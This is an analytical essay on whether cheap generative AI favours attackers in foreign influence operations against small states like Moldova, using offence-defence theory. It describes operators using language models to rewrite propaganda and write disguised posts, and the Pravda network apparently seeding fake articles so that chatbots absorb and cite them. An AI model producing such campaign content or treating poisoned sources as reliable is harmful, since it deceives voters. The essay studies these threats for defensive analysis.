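# Cheap generative AI and the offence-defence balance for small states

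## Which states and which kind of influence is the question about?

Governments have long tried to sway politics in other countries without revealing their role. They have planted newspaper stories, paid friendly parties and, since the 2010s, run fake accounts on social media. Analysts call such a campaign an influence operation, meaning a coordinated and usually hidden effort to shape another society's opinions or politics. In the past few years, the people who run these operations have gained access to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request at very little cost per item.

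Much of the worry about AI-generated influence campaigns concerns countries that are small, or whose territory or choice of allies a stronger power disputes. Moldova, with roughly 2.4 million people, cannot keep hundreds of analysts watching foreign campaigns, as a large state can. If fake content has become cheap but countering it has not, such countries may be more exposed than they were a few years ago, and more exposed than large ones. Testing that claim requires some agreement on which countries count as small and which activities count as influence operations, but scholars and governments define both in several ways.

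### Small states and contested states

Small states are usually defined by population. Most political scientists and economists draw the line at 10 or 15 million residents, though some go as low as one million, according to *Studying small states* (Thorhallsson, 2018), a review of the field. The Commonwealth Secretariat uses 1.5 million, according to a book review in The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs, but it also treats Jamaica and Namibia as small because they share many features of the countries below the line. The lower cut-offs give odd results for anyone interested in foreign pressure. At 1.5 million, for example, Malta and Estonia are small, but Moldova, Latvia and Armenia are not.

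Territory and economic output are worse single measures of a state's size than population. Thorhallsson points out that a state with little land can be powerful, and a poor state with many people can grow rich, as China did. A small population is harder to overcome because it limits the size of the army, the economy and the diplomatic service.

Other scholars have given up on a universal cut-off and define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship that it cannot change, a view Thorhallsson credits to Wivel and Mouritzen. Denmark, for example, is small relative to Germany but large relative to Iceland. This definition suits foreign influence because every operation has a sender and a target. A small state here is therefore one with few people and resources compared with the powers that try to influence it.

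Absolute size still matters for funding. A team that monitors television and Telegram channels in the national language costs about as much in a country of two million people as in one of twenty million, but the smaller country has a tenth as many taxpayers to fund it.

"Contested state" has a narrow academic meaning and a broader one. *Contested statehood*, a study of the four homelands that apartheid South Africa declared independent, applies the term to entities whose right to be states was challenged by the rest of the world. Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia, is a current case. According to a 2018 Carnegie Endowment essay, Russia and three other states recognised it. Kosienkowski, in *Four Problems of De Facto State Studies*, finds that no definition has won broad acceptance among specialists and that "unrecognised", "de facto" and "contested" are competing labels.

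The broader meaning includes full members of the United Nations. Mylonas (2019), in *The Geopolitics of De Facto States*, notes that breakaway entities and armed movements contest the sovereignty of some of the 193 members. For foreign influence, it makes sense to go further and call a state contested when a stronger power disputes its sovereignty, territory or international alignment. Alignment is included because a power can accept a neighbour's borders but not its choice of partners. Armenia, which has been moving away from Russia and towards the European Union, is contested mainly over its alignment.

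Moldova is both small and contested. Transnistria declared independence from it in 1991, Russian troops remain there, and Moscow opposes Moldova's course towards EU membership. Taiwan is contested in the strongest sense, since China claims the whole island and only about a dozen governments recognise it as a state. But it has about 23 million people and a rich, technically advanced economy, and is small only compared with China. Malta is small and nobody disputes its sovereignty, while Ukraine is contested but too populous to count as small by any of the usual cut-offs. The distinction matters because either property could explain a heavy campaign against Moldova.

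### What counts as an influence operation

The European Union's term is foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, defines FIMI in its yearly report as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could harm, a society's values, procedures and political processes (EEAS 2026). The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The actor may or may not be a state, and may work through proxies inside the target country.

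The EU's definition does not require the information to be false. A network of fake citizens who post only true but embarrassing stories about a minister would qualify. It would not meet the definition in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper from a European centre on hybrid threats. That definition requires a coordinated campaign, false or knowingly distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. The EU's definition is more practical for investigators, who can often show that accounts are fake and coordinated without judging whether each post is true. It also covers efforts to silence people, such as pressure on exiled critics of the Chinese government and their families.

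Three neighbouring activities need separating out, and all three have blurred edges.

*Open diplomacy* seeks influence while making clear who is speaking. For example, *Disinformation diplomacy*, by the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, describes the BBC World Service as a source of soft power and recommends more funding for it, partly from the defence budget. State ownership alone is therefore little evidence of manipulation. But open outlets can also serve a manipulative campaign. Of the 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the EEAS data for 2025, 9.5% were official or state-controlled, while the other 90.5% hid their ties to a state or only appeared aligned with one.

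*Cyberattacks* target machines and data. They overlap with influence operations when hackers steal documents in order to publish them, as Russian military intelligence did during the 2016 US presidential campaign. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes two other operations that combined hacking with disinformation, one known as Ghostwriter and an unrelated one from Azerbaijan. According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), US intelligence agencies make a related distinction for elections. Interference concerns the practical conduct of the vote, while influence also covers attempts to shape the outcome or undermine the process.

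*Domestic campaigning* can be as deceptive as a foreign influence operation. The difference is that somebody abroad directs or pays for an influence operation, which outsiders often cannot see. In June 2026 DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, reported on two networks working around the same Philippine activist pages on Facebook. A domestic network was attacking the activists, and a Chinese one was using their pages to attack the government. A foreign state can also hire locals. In 2025 Meta broke up two campaigns in Africa run by hired locals, probably for clients in Russia.

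### The stages of a campaign

Defenders describe these operations using a military idea, the kill chain, which breaks an attack into steps so that they can look for the earliest one to disrupt. Nimmo and Hutchins, who based their model on their experience at Meta, count ten steps and argue that blocking a single one can disrupt at least part of an operation. DISARM, a shared catalogue of disinformation techniques, has sixteen, according to Nisos' *The Cyber5 Podcast*. Six steps are enough to show where AI makes a difference.

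In *planning*, the sponsor picks a target, an aim, a budget and the timing, and decides who will do the work. Contractors are attractive because they let a government deny involvement. The Social Design Agency, a Russian company under EU sanctions, is one of two firms behind a long-running operation that investigators call Doppelgänger. The EEAS found that Russian operations around elections in 2025 repeatedly attacked leaders months ahead, then exploited divisions within the country, and finally attacked the integrity of the vote.

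*Content* means the articles, comments, images, voices and videos, and their translations. The EEAS estimates that Operation Overload, a network aligned with Russia, produced more than 700 videos in 2025.

Operators build *personas and outlets* so that their content seems to come from a plausible source. These include inauthentic accounts, which hide who runs them or pretend to be someone else, and invented news sites. Doppelgänger copies the look of real news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point*. Fake accounts are also sold commercially. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and took down a network behind 49 million fake accounts, which its customers used for many kinds of illicit activity.

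*Distribution* means getting the content in front of people, often through groups of accounts with different roles. On X and Bluesky, Operation Overload posts its videos from one set of accounts and reshares them from another.

Nimmo and Hutchins use *engagement* to mean any attempt, successful or not, to draw in people outside the operation, whether by replying to them, recruiting them or persuading an influencer to pass something on. Spamouflage, a large Chinese network, added popular hashtags to its posts but typically got no response from anyone outside its own accounts. In reporting, a count of posts can easily be mistaken for a measure of influence.

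*Offline work* covers payments to politicians and organisers, support for proxy parties, vote buying and hired protesters. Ahead of Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election, DFRLab listed illicit funding among the main risks, alongside disinformation and cyber-enabled operations. Language models help little with tasks such as delivering cash to a party organiser.

Few campaigns use every stage, and the order varies, which is why Nimmo and Hutchins call their links modular. Some operations consist of little more than content and distribution, and cheap text and video should change those most.

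### Who appears in the public record

Researchers have mostly documented influence operations by Russia and China. The EEAS analysed 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the remaining 65%, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. A large unattributed share is normal in this field. In *Laura Jasper on the AI threat* (Zylbeari, 2025), Jasper, of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, says attribution is a matter of probability because sponsors use proxies, false flags and commercial tools.

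Iran, a regional power, also ran influence campaigns aimed at the United States around the 2024 election, which *Online Influence Campaigns* compares with the Russian and Chinese ones. In the best-documented Western case, the US military set out in spring 2020 to discredit Chinese vaccines and medical supplies, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The News International's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*. Posts in Tagalog told Filipinos that both Covid and the vaccine came from China and that China could not be trusted. Angelo's (2026) *Funders keep missing disinformation's real battleground* recounts that at least 300 accounts posed as Filipinos when the Chinese Sinovac vaccine was the only one available to most of the country. The campaign spread to Central Asia and the Middle East before it ended in mid-2021. Donald Trump's defence secretary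 had approved it, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*.

Journalists took three years to expose that campaign, and research on the field suggests why. In *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong*, Ong and Jackson (2026) draw on more than 100 people working in the Global South and argue that mainstream disinformation research is disconnected from their priorities. In Angelo's account of the paper, Western government money steers local researchers towards studying Chinese and Russian propaganda. One Brazilian participant said such work would come 73rd on a list of priorities. The Philippine campaign prompted almost no follow-up inquiry.

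Geography adds to the bias. When the Carnegie Endowment (2022) surveyed specialists on influence operations, the respondents were heavily concentrated in North America and Europe, though almost half described their work as global. Carnegie's *Global Perspectives on Influence Operations Investigations* (2022) reports that investigators elsewhere, "especially smaller countries", lacked data, funding, training and contacts at the platforms. The EEAS acknowledges that its sample is not representative and leaves out some regions and languages. Of the posts and other items it logged, 88% came from X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than its competitors do.

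The number of recorded incidents in a small country may therefore reflect how closely the EU or anyone else was looking, rather than how often the country was targeted. The evidence is also far better on Russian and Chinese operations than on anyone else's, so conclusions from it hold mainly for countries that those two powers care about.

### Two comparisons

"More exposed" can mean that a country faces more attempts, that the attempts reach more of its people, or that they change more votes and decisions. Each meaning requires comparisons both over time and between countries.

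For the first, the dividing line falls around 2022. Hanhijärvi finds that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least that year. The Philippine campaign is an earlier example, in which a rich state used a few hundred fake accounts to reach a poorer one in its own language more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. AI is now common. The EEAS counted 41 incidents involving it in 2024 and 147 in 2025, or 27% of that year's total. We cannot tell from these counts how many of the 147 would have happened anyway with paid writers and voice actors. To estimate that, we need to know what the same money now buys an attacker and what it buys the defender, which is the subject of the theory of offence-defence balance.

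Incidents per head are a poor basis for comparing countries. The EEAS recorded 94 incidents against Moldova in 2025, 71 against Germany and 51 against the United States. Germany has about 35 times Moldova's population, so Moldova had far more incidents per head. But Moldova held a parliamentary election that year, and the EEAS had reason to watch it closely as an EU candidate. Armenia, a country of similar size, had only 18 incidents. Incident counts also don't show how many people were reached, since one fake video can reach a whole country or nobody. A fairer test would hold the attacker's spending fixed and compare the share of each electorate it reaches and the share of each government's budget that an adequate response would take.

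## What does it mean for an offence-defence balance to favour the attacker?

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. The idea comes from the study of armies and borders, and researchers have since applied it to hacking and, more recently, to AI. The claim that attack is cheaper than defence is too vague unless it specifies how much attack, against how much defence, and with what result. All three are harder to determine for influence operations.

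### The price of conquest

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its modern form in 1978. He wanted to explain why states that only wish to be left alone still end up in arms races and wars. A state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who then arm too, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because striking first then becomes the safest way for a state to protect itself. When defending is easier, as it was in the trenches of the First World War, a state can strengthen its defences without alarming its neighbours.

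Jervis asked both how much defence it takes to offset a dollar of attack and how much a state gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the first question. In a much-quoted example from 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A lower ratio is better for the attacker. At 1:1, the attacker can win by matching the defender's spending.

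In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Lynn-Jones's definition is similar but treats the ratio as constant, so if $3 million of attacking forces beats $1 million of defending forces, $6 million must beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tied the ratio to a particular level of defence, so it can change when the defender spends more.

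In the same year, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) listed ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. Van Evera uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, though it is almost never easier than defence. The balance depends on geography, military doctrine, alliances and the popularity of governments as well as weapons, and a government that wrongly believes attack is easy will behave much as if it were. Unpopular governments are more open to subversion from abroad, which Van Evera calls "a form of offense". In 1792, for example, revolutionary France and monarchical Austria each feared that the other would subvert it, and both became more aggressive. Influence operations closely resemble the subversion they feared.

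### From a ratio to a function

Both cost ratios treat an attack as something that either succeeds or fails. Many attacks do neither. A cyberattack on a power grid may cut supply to one district or ten, and nobody can be sure beforehand which it will be. For this reason Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, begin with a function instead of a ratio:

E[S] = F(A, D)

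A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S measures how well the attack goes. E[S] is the success the attacker can expect on average. Economists who study conflict call such a formula a contest success function. For an invasion, S could be the area captured, its economic value, or simply whether the invasion succeeds. The investments could be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as armoured divisions, or in the welfare each side gives up to make them. Dollars are the easiest to count, but the loss of welfare often drives a government's choices.

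Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two metrics from the function. The ratio-for-success fixes the result the attacker wants, here written s, and looks for the cheapest attack that can be expected to achieve it:

R_s(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

The balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that yields s. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's investment in the numerator so that a higher number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's attacker-to-defender ratio of 3:1 therefore becomes one third.

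Success-from-a-ratio fixes the relative spending and looks at the result. If the defender invests r times as much as the attacker, the attacker's expected success is

F_r(D) = F(D/r, D)

When r = 1, the metric measures how far an attacker gets against a defender who spends the same amount. Van Evera had suggested verbal versions of both metrics in a footnote. The first is the chance that an aggressor conquers a target with comparable resources, and the second is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest.

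Both metrics depend on D. So the balance between two countries can shift without any new invention, simply because both of them spend more.

### Walls, gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a border wall. To use invented figures, suppose a wall along a 100-kilometre border costs $1 million per kilometre. The attacker can send a force through an open gap for $10 million, but needs $200 million to break through a finished wall.

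If a defender fortifies 20 kilometres of a 100-kilometre border at $1 million per kilometre, and the attacker can go round for $10 million, the ratio-for-success (the defender's spending divided by the attacker's) is 2. At 90 kilometres the attacker can still go round for $10 million, and the ratio is 9. The extra $70 million has gained the defender nothing, so on this metric the balance has moved steadily towards the attacker. Fortifying the last 10 kilometres raises the attacker's cost to $200 million, and the ratio drops to 0.5. France had a similar experience in 1940, when Germany invaded through the stretch of frontier that the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not cover. France had not extended the line partly because of the cost.

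The pattern in which rising investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender is OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it in simplified models of two quite different contests. In the model of a ground invasion, the defender spreads troops evenly along the front because it cannot tell where the blow will fall, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. In the cyber model, both sides search the same software for undiscovered flaws, and the attacker gains a usable one only where the defender has not found it first. With N flaws in total, the cyber model's formula is

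E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

A standard model of missiles fired at a ship behaves differently. If each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its target, and each missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

The table shows the results of the three formulas when both sides invest equally. It assumes that the front has ten points and that the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through at any of them. One unit is the largest force that can usefully stand at one point. The cyber case assumes ten flaws, and the missile case assumes an interceptor that works half the time against missiles that never miss (P = 0.5, Q = 1).

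| Units invested by each side | Invasion: force that breaks through | Cyber: flaws the attacker alone knows | Missiles: hits on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The attacker's gains at the top of the invasion and cyber columns come from what Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. When both sides have little, the attacker can find a place where the defender has less. The zeros at the bottom come from defensive saturation. The front has a limited number of points and the software a limited number of flaws, so once the defender has covered nearly all of them, the attacker has almost none left to exploit.

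The other two conditions are that full coverage of any one point is enough to stop the attack there, and that the overall attack fails if it fails at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the four conditions together are sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary.

Missile defence probably cannot reach saturation. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, partly because they would get in each other's way. As both sides spend more, the number of missiles that hit the ship therefore keeps rising, with no turning point.

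### Putting influence into the formula

Analysts still apply the theory mostly to military problems, including those of contested states. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use criteria from Glaser and Kaufmann to judge whether drones help Taiwan defend itself against China, and conclude that they can if Taiwan can buy them cheaply and keep producing them. One of the four criteria is territorial goals, which an influence operation usually lacks, so each variable in the formula has to be redefined.

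A, the attacker's investment, is the easiest term to specify. It covers what the sponsor spends on content, fake accounts, distribution, and payments to people inside the target country. Analysts can measure it in dollars or in capabilities, such as the number of posts or of convincing personas in the local language. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can shift a balance: by creating a new form of conflict, by changing the function F for an old one, or by raising the amounts each side effectively invests. Generative AI mainly raises the amounts, since the same budget now pays for many more posts, and a measure in dollars would miss that increase.

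OD-scaling describes what happens when both sides grow in step, so it doesn't cover cases where one side grows faster. If AI multiplies the attacker's output by ten and the defender's by two, the change in the ratio matters more than how outcomes would scale if both grew equally. In the missile example, five of ten missiles get past ten interceptors. With a hundred missiles and twenty interceptors, ninety get through.

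Many parties contribute to D. A government pays for monitoring, official rebuttals and investigations of illegal funding. Platforms pay for teams that remove inauthentic accounts, and newspapers and volunteers do much of the fact-checking. In their cyber model, Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing flaws as a single defender, and one could do the same here. But a small state controls only part of D. It cannot order an American or Chinese platform to hire more people who read its language. Some defences, such as a public broadcaster that people already trust, exist before any of this money is spent.

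S has no natural unit. Four candidates come up most often, and each has its own trouble.

People usually have votes in mind as the outcome of a campaign. Election results are exact, but they don't show how many votes the campaign changed, because nobody can rerun the election without it. The importance of a given effect also depends on the margin. A shift of half a percentage point can decide a close race but not a landslide, so the same F(A, D) can matter a great deal in one election and very little in another.

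Turnout is easy to count but hard to explain, since bad weather, a dull contest and a boycott all lower it. Trust in institutions changes slowly and for many reasons, including governments' own failures. Defensive measures also affect it, because constant official warnings about foreign manipulation may persuade people that nothing they read is reliable.

Policy is closest to what a sponsor ultimately wants, such as keeping a neighbour out of an alliance. But policy can take years to change, and governments rarely attribute a change to a foreign campaign. Analysts are left with posts, views and shares, which they can count but which are many steps removed from any of the four. Experiments are needed to measure how far such exposure changes minds. Without that measurement, an analyst can fill in A and make a fair guess at D, but still not know F.

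### Can a defender cover everything?

An influence operation's attack surface is every combination of audience, platform and topic, whereas an invasion's is a front of limited length. A country with five audiences, six widely used platforms and ten current political topics has 300 combinations to watch, and each new topic, such as a scandal or price rise, adds thirty more. The cyber model assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides are searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that in practice defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones arrive. Public debate produces new topics every day, so the defender looks even less likely to reach saturation than a ship under missile fire does.

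A defender who covers every point may also fail to stop the attack at any one of them. A company can close a software flaw by patching it, but a fact-check usually arrives after some people have seen the false claim. Many of them never see the correction, and others do not believe it. On both conditions, defending against influence operations looks harder than defending against invasion.

Another difference favours the defender. One fake post hardly ever changes a country, whereas a single missile can sink a ship. The Chinese network Spamouflage had many gaps in the defence to exploit, but outsiders mostly ignored its posts and its operators gained little. Voters' attention is also limited, so each extra post competes with the sponsor's other posts as well as with football and family news. The unlimited rise in the missile column is therefore a poor guide to the effects of fake posts, even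 if it is a fair guide to how much material gets past the defence.

A general can cover a longer front with more money and soldiers, but a government that tries to cover the whole public conversation soon runs into people's right to take part in it. Foreign campaigns repeat opinions that some citizens hold sincerely, and those citizens then share the material. Removing every post that echoes a foreign line would remove theirs too. Much of what the EU calls foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is also legal, so the authorities have no basis for stopping it.

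Extra defence may be affordable in dollars, but the loss to society's welfare grows quickly, because beyond some point the defender gives up the freedom it set out to protect. It may also be helping the attacker, if the campaign's message was that the government censors its critics. An authoritarian state that blocks foreign platforms does not care about losing that freedom and can come much closer to saturation. That gives Russia or China a defensive advantage over the democracies they target that does not come from technology.

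Open societies have some defences that barely restrict freedom. Exposing who pays for a campaign or taking down accounts with invented owners restricts nobody's honest speech. The constraint is only that these societies cannot respond to a tenfold rise in A by buying ten times as much of every kind of defence.

### Is the concept too vague to use?

Jack Levy complained as early as 1984 that scholars used the term "offence-defence balance" in too many senses for it to explain much, and the complaint has lasted. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) lists the usual criticisms of the theory, which are that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones, that governments misjudge the balance, and that other factors explain wars better. Critics of Van Evera said that his definition covers nearly everything because it includes geography, alliances and domestic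 politics, so "war is likelier when conquest is easy" is nearly a tautology. Several scholars tested versions of the theory against the record of wars and battles and found that it failed.

Lynn-Jones, who defends offence-defence theory, finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive but accepts some criticism of how the balance is defined, and recommends accepting several theories instead of looking for a single balance. These theories deal with different levels (global, regional, or a single pair of states) and explain different things. This helps in analysing influence, because we can describe a balance between Russia and Moldova over elections without assuming that the same balance holds between China and Taiwan.

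Analysts have tried for longer to quantify the offence-defence balance in hacking, but Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of a million. People who discuss the cyber balance may mean spending, damage, the power to coerce, or inconvenience. Lohn concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it matters little who is ahead now, because governments want to push the balance towards defence either way. The useful question is whether and how AI shifts it.

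Lohn considered how better AI would affect nine published arguments that cyber favours offence and nine that it favours defence. Some arguments grew stronger, some grew weaker and some did not change, so there was no overall verdict. The same exercise would work for influence operations. For example, one of the nine arguments for offence is that attackers need only one success, but this is rarely true of fake posts. Another is that attackers choose when to strike, which clearly applies to a country with a scheduled election.

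Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that sweeping claims about the balance in cyberspace are misguided, because the costs of an operation depend mainly on the skills of the organisations involved and not on technology alone. Slayton instead compares a particular pair of opponents, subtracting what the operation costs each side from what it is worth to them. An analysis of Stuxnet, the sabotage software that struck Iran's nuclear programme, shows how far value and skill can reduce an attacker's apparent advantage.

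Both points apply well to influence operations. An operator who writes flawless Romanian with the help of a language model may still not know which Moldovan politicians people joke about, and a cheap campaign that changes nothing is still a waste of money. A companion policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, adds that cyber attack and defence draw on similar skills, so training for one helps with the other. This is less true of influence operations, because running fake accounts teaches a government little about rebuilding trust in its election commission.

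Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) apply the offence-defence balance directly to AI and disinformation in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They sort the relevant factors into six groups: what a model can do, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how its developers release it, what safeguards it has, and the political setting. They argue that attackers often have a built-in advantage, because making a deepfake takes accessible tools and little coordination, while detection and response require many parties to work together and keep adapting.

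That argument is plausible, but Corsi and colleagues offer no measurements for it and name measurement as the next step. Their worked example on disinformation has twelve rows, and only three mention how defenders could use the same capability. They also treat society as a whole as the target and deliberately set aside pairs of opponents. This is sensible for judging the release of a model, but it means their scheme cannot rank Moldova against Germany. They mention in passing that people held back by language barriers or a lack of technical expertise may be unable to use AI for defence, which would most affect countries whose languages the models handle badly.

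### Is a shift towards the attacker always bad?

Most of the literature assumes that a larger offensive advantage leaves states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges this with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. In the model, welfare is U-shaped as the offensive advantage grows. States do best when defence is strong, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst in the middle, where deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still break out are long and destructive. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper, so states do better than in the middle, though worse than under strong defence.

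This reassurance does not extend to influence campaigns. In the model, both states can attack, and the fear of being attacked keeps each in check. Moldova has no comparable way to threaten Russian politics, where the state controls television and blocks foreign platforms. A successful influence campaign also does not end the contest the way a quick conquest does, since there is another election a few years later. The model's account of the middle range does seem to apply. A small state may pay every year for a defence that is large by its own standards and still lets a good deal of influence through.

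### What is left for influence

No one can state the offence-defence balance for influence campaigns as 3:1 or any other fixed ratio, because success has no agreed unit and the defence has no single budget. The function F(A, D) is still useful because anyone who uses it to claim that attackers have the advantage has to specify the attacker, the defender and the result. The share of an electorate that sees a campaign's material is a reasonable proxy for the result, though it is not the sponsor's final goal.

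OD-scaling is useful here only as a warning. The rising half of the curve, where the attacker exploits gaps, fits influence operations fairly well. The falling half depends on saturation, where the defender has covered the gaps. An open society can't reach that point, because the surface it would have to cover is not finite and it has no right to cover all of it. A government should therefore not expect that matching the attacker's growth will eventually make it safe. Whether a small budget leaves a country stuck on the rising half depends on fixed costs and on help from allies.

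Lohn's question about the direction of change is the one that evidence can best answer, and the ratio-for-success shows what that evidence must include. Suppose a campaign that reaches a tenth of the voters costs $100,000, of which $20,000 goes on writing and translation. If AI cuts that part by 90%, the same campaign costs $82,000, a modest gain for the attacker. If writing and translation had cost $70,000, the total would fall to $37,000. So a large fall in the price of text may change the balance a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the sponsor's other costs.

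## What does generative AI make cheaper for a foreign influence campaign?

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts during that year's US election, had a team of 400 people making content. At its height the team published almost 1,000 pieces a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025). That is two or three pieces a week per person, so unless the count leaves out a great deal, most of the work was something other than writing.

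How much AI saves a sponsor depends on what else the sponsor has to pay for. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models to make campaigns easier to scale and to make expensive tactics, such as personalised messages, cheaper. Nearly four years later, the forecast looks right for text, translation and fake personas, but much weaker for the stages of a campaign that depend on real audiences, money and people inside the target country.

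### What happened when one outlet switched to AI

The best field measurement comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the site's 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, using a nearly complete record of its posts that the team had collected before the exposure.

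In the middle of that period, on 20 September 2023, the operators changed their methods. Before then, they copied articles word for word from a few partisan sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original site's name with their own site's. Afterwards, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the operators forgot to delete notes that the model had added to its text, one of which named the model.

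After the switch, the operators published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The comparison is with the busier part of the earlier period, because the operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the gain. Articles also covered a wider range of topics, with the average on a standard measure of topic breadth rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Guns and crime came up more often, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, which is part of an editor's job.

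To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible. The study compared two kinds of propaganda in a survey, and only persuasion experiments can show how far either kind changes minds.

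If the operators' staff and budget stayed the same, a 2.4-fold rise in output cut the cost per article by 58%. But nobody outside the operation knows what it spent, and Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. The figure is also weak evidence about the savings from replacing paid writers, since copying and pasting was already almost free. The operators' main gain was being able to choose an article's tone and reword the text so that a search engine could no longer trace it to its source.

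Most of those articles were there to make DC Weekly look respectable, so that readers would believe its invented stories. It published over a dozen of these, largely about Ukrainian corruption. The best known falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress. AI made the thousands of ordinary articles cheaper to produce, but somebody still had to invent the false stories, and they still needed well-known people to repeat them.

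### Translation and the protection of a small language

A small language used to offer some protection, because a sponsor had to pay for writers and translators no matter how few people would read their work. As a hypothetical example, a team costing $200,000 a year would cost one cent per resident in a country of 20 million people and ten cents in a country of two million. If AI cuts the cost by 90%, those figures fall to a tenth of a cent and one cent. The small country is still ten times as expensive per head, but the difference has shrunk from nine cents to less than one, which hardly any sponsor would notice.

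The Pravda network, a group of more than 200 pro-Russian websites, shows what sponsors do when translation costs almost nothing. Hanhijärvi notes that it publishes in Irish and Welsh, languages for which a sponsor would be unlikely to hire a team of Russian propagandists. The sites publish thousands of articles a day but have little appeal to human readers. Hanhijärvi suspects that the intended readers are AI chatbots, which are trained on web text and also look up pages when they answer. Wikipedia articles and chatbots have cited the sites as sources. It is hard to prove that this was the plan, but it is easier to try in a language with few web pages, where a few thousand fake articles make up a larger share of what a model can find.

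The language barrier never protected all small states equally. Moldova had little protection to lose, since many Moldovans read Russian and a Russian sponsor could reach them without a translator. Georgia had more protection because it has its own language and script.

Grammatical text may still not sound local. In the most recent evidence, which is on African languages, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports large and uneven gaps between models' performance in English and in other languages. The gaps hinder both sides, because the automated tools that platforms use to find fake accounts and hate speech also work worse in those languages. An attacker can write in a regional or colonial language instead, or hire a local person to correct the text, but the defender can't choose the language of the attack. Weak models therefore probably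 hurt the defender more, although results for African languages may not hold for Armenian or Georgian, which have different histories online and different amounts of training text.

Access to good models doesn't guarantee good language either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a Russian campaign to promote a fake research body called the International Burke Institute. Its operators used ChatGPT to write fluent social media posts and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. Yet an article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators had apparently put a draft in a Slavic language through an ordinary translation program, although they were using ChatGPT, a far better tool, for the posts.

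### Fake people

AI has made the visible parts of fake personas and outlets very cheap to produce. According to Hanhijärvi, the Russian network CopyCop gave its hundreds of fake news sites invented journalists with AI-generated identities, though the pictures were mostly of medium or low quality. One operator in the Burke Institute campaign used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several very similar sites under other names. Operators who are exposed now lose less work than they did when a convincing outlet took months to build.

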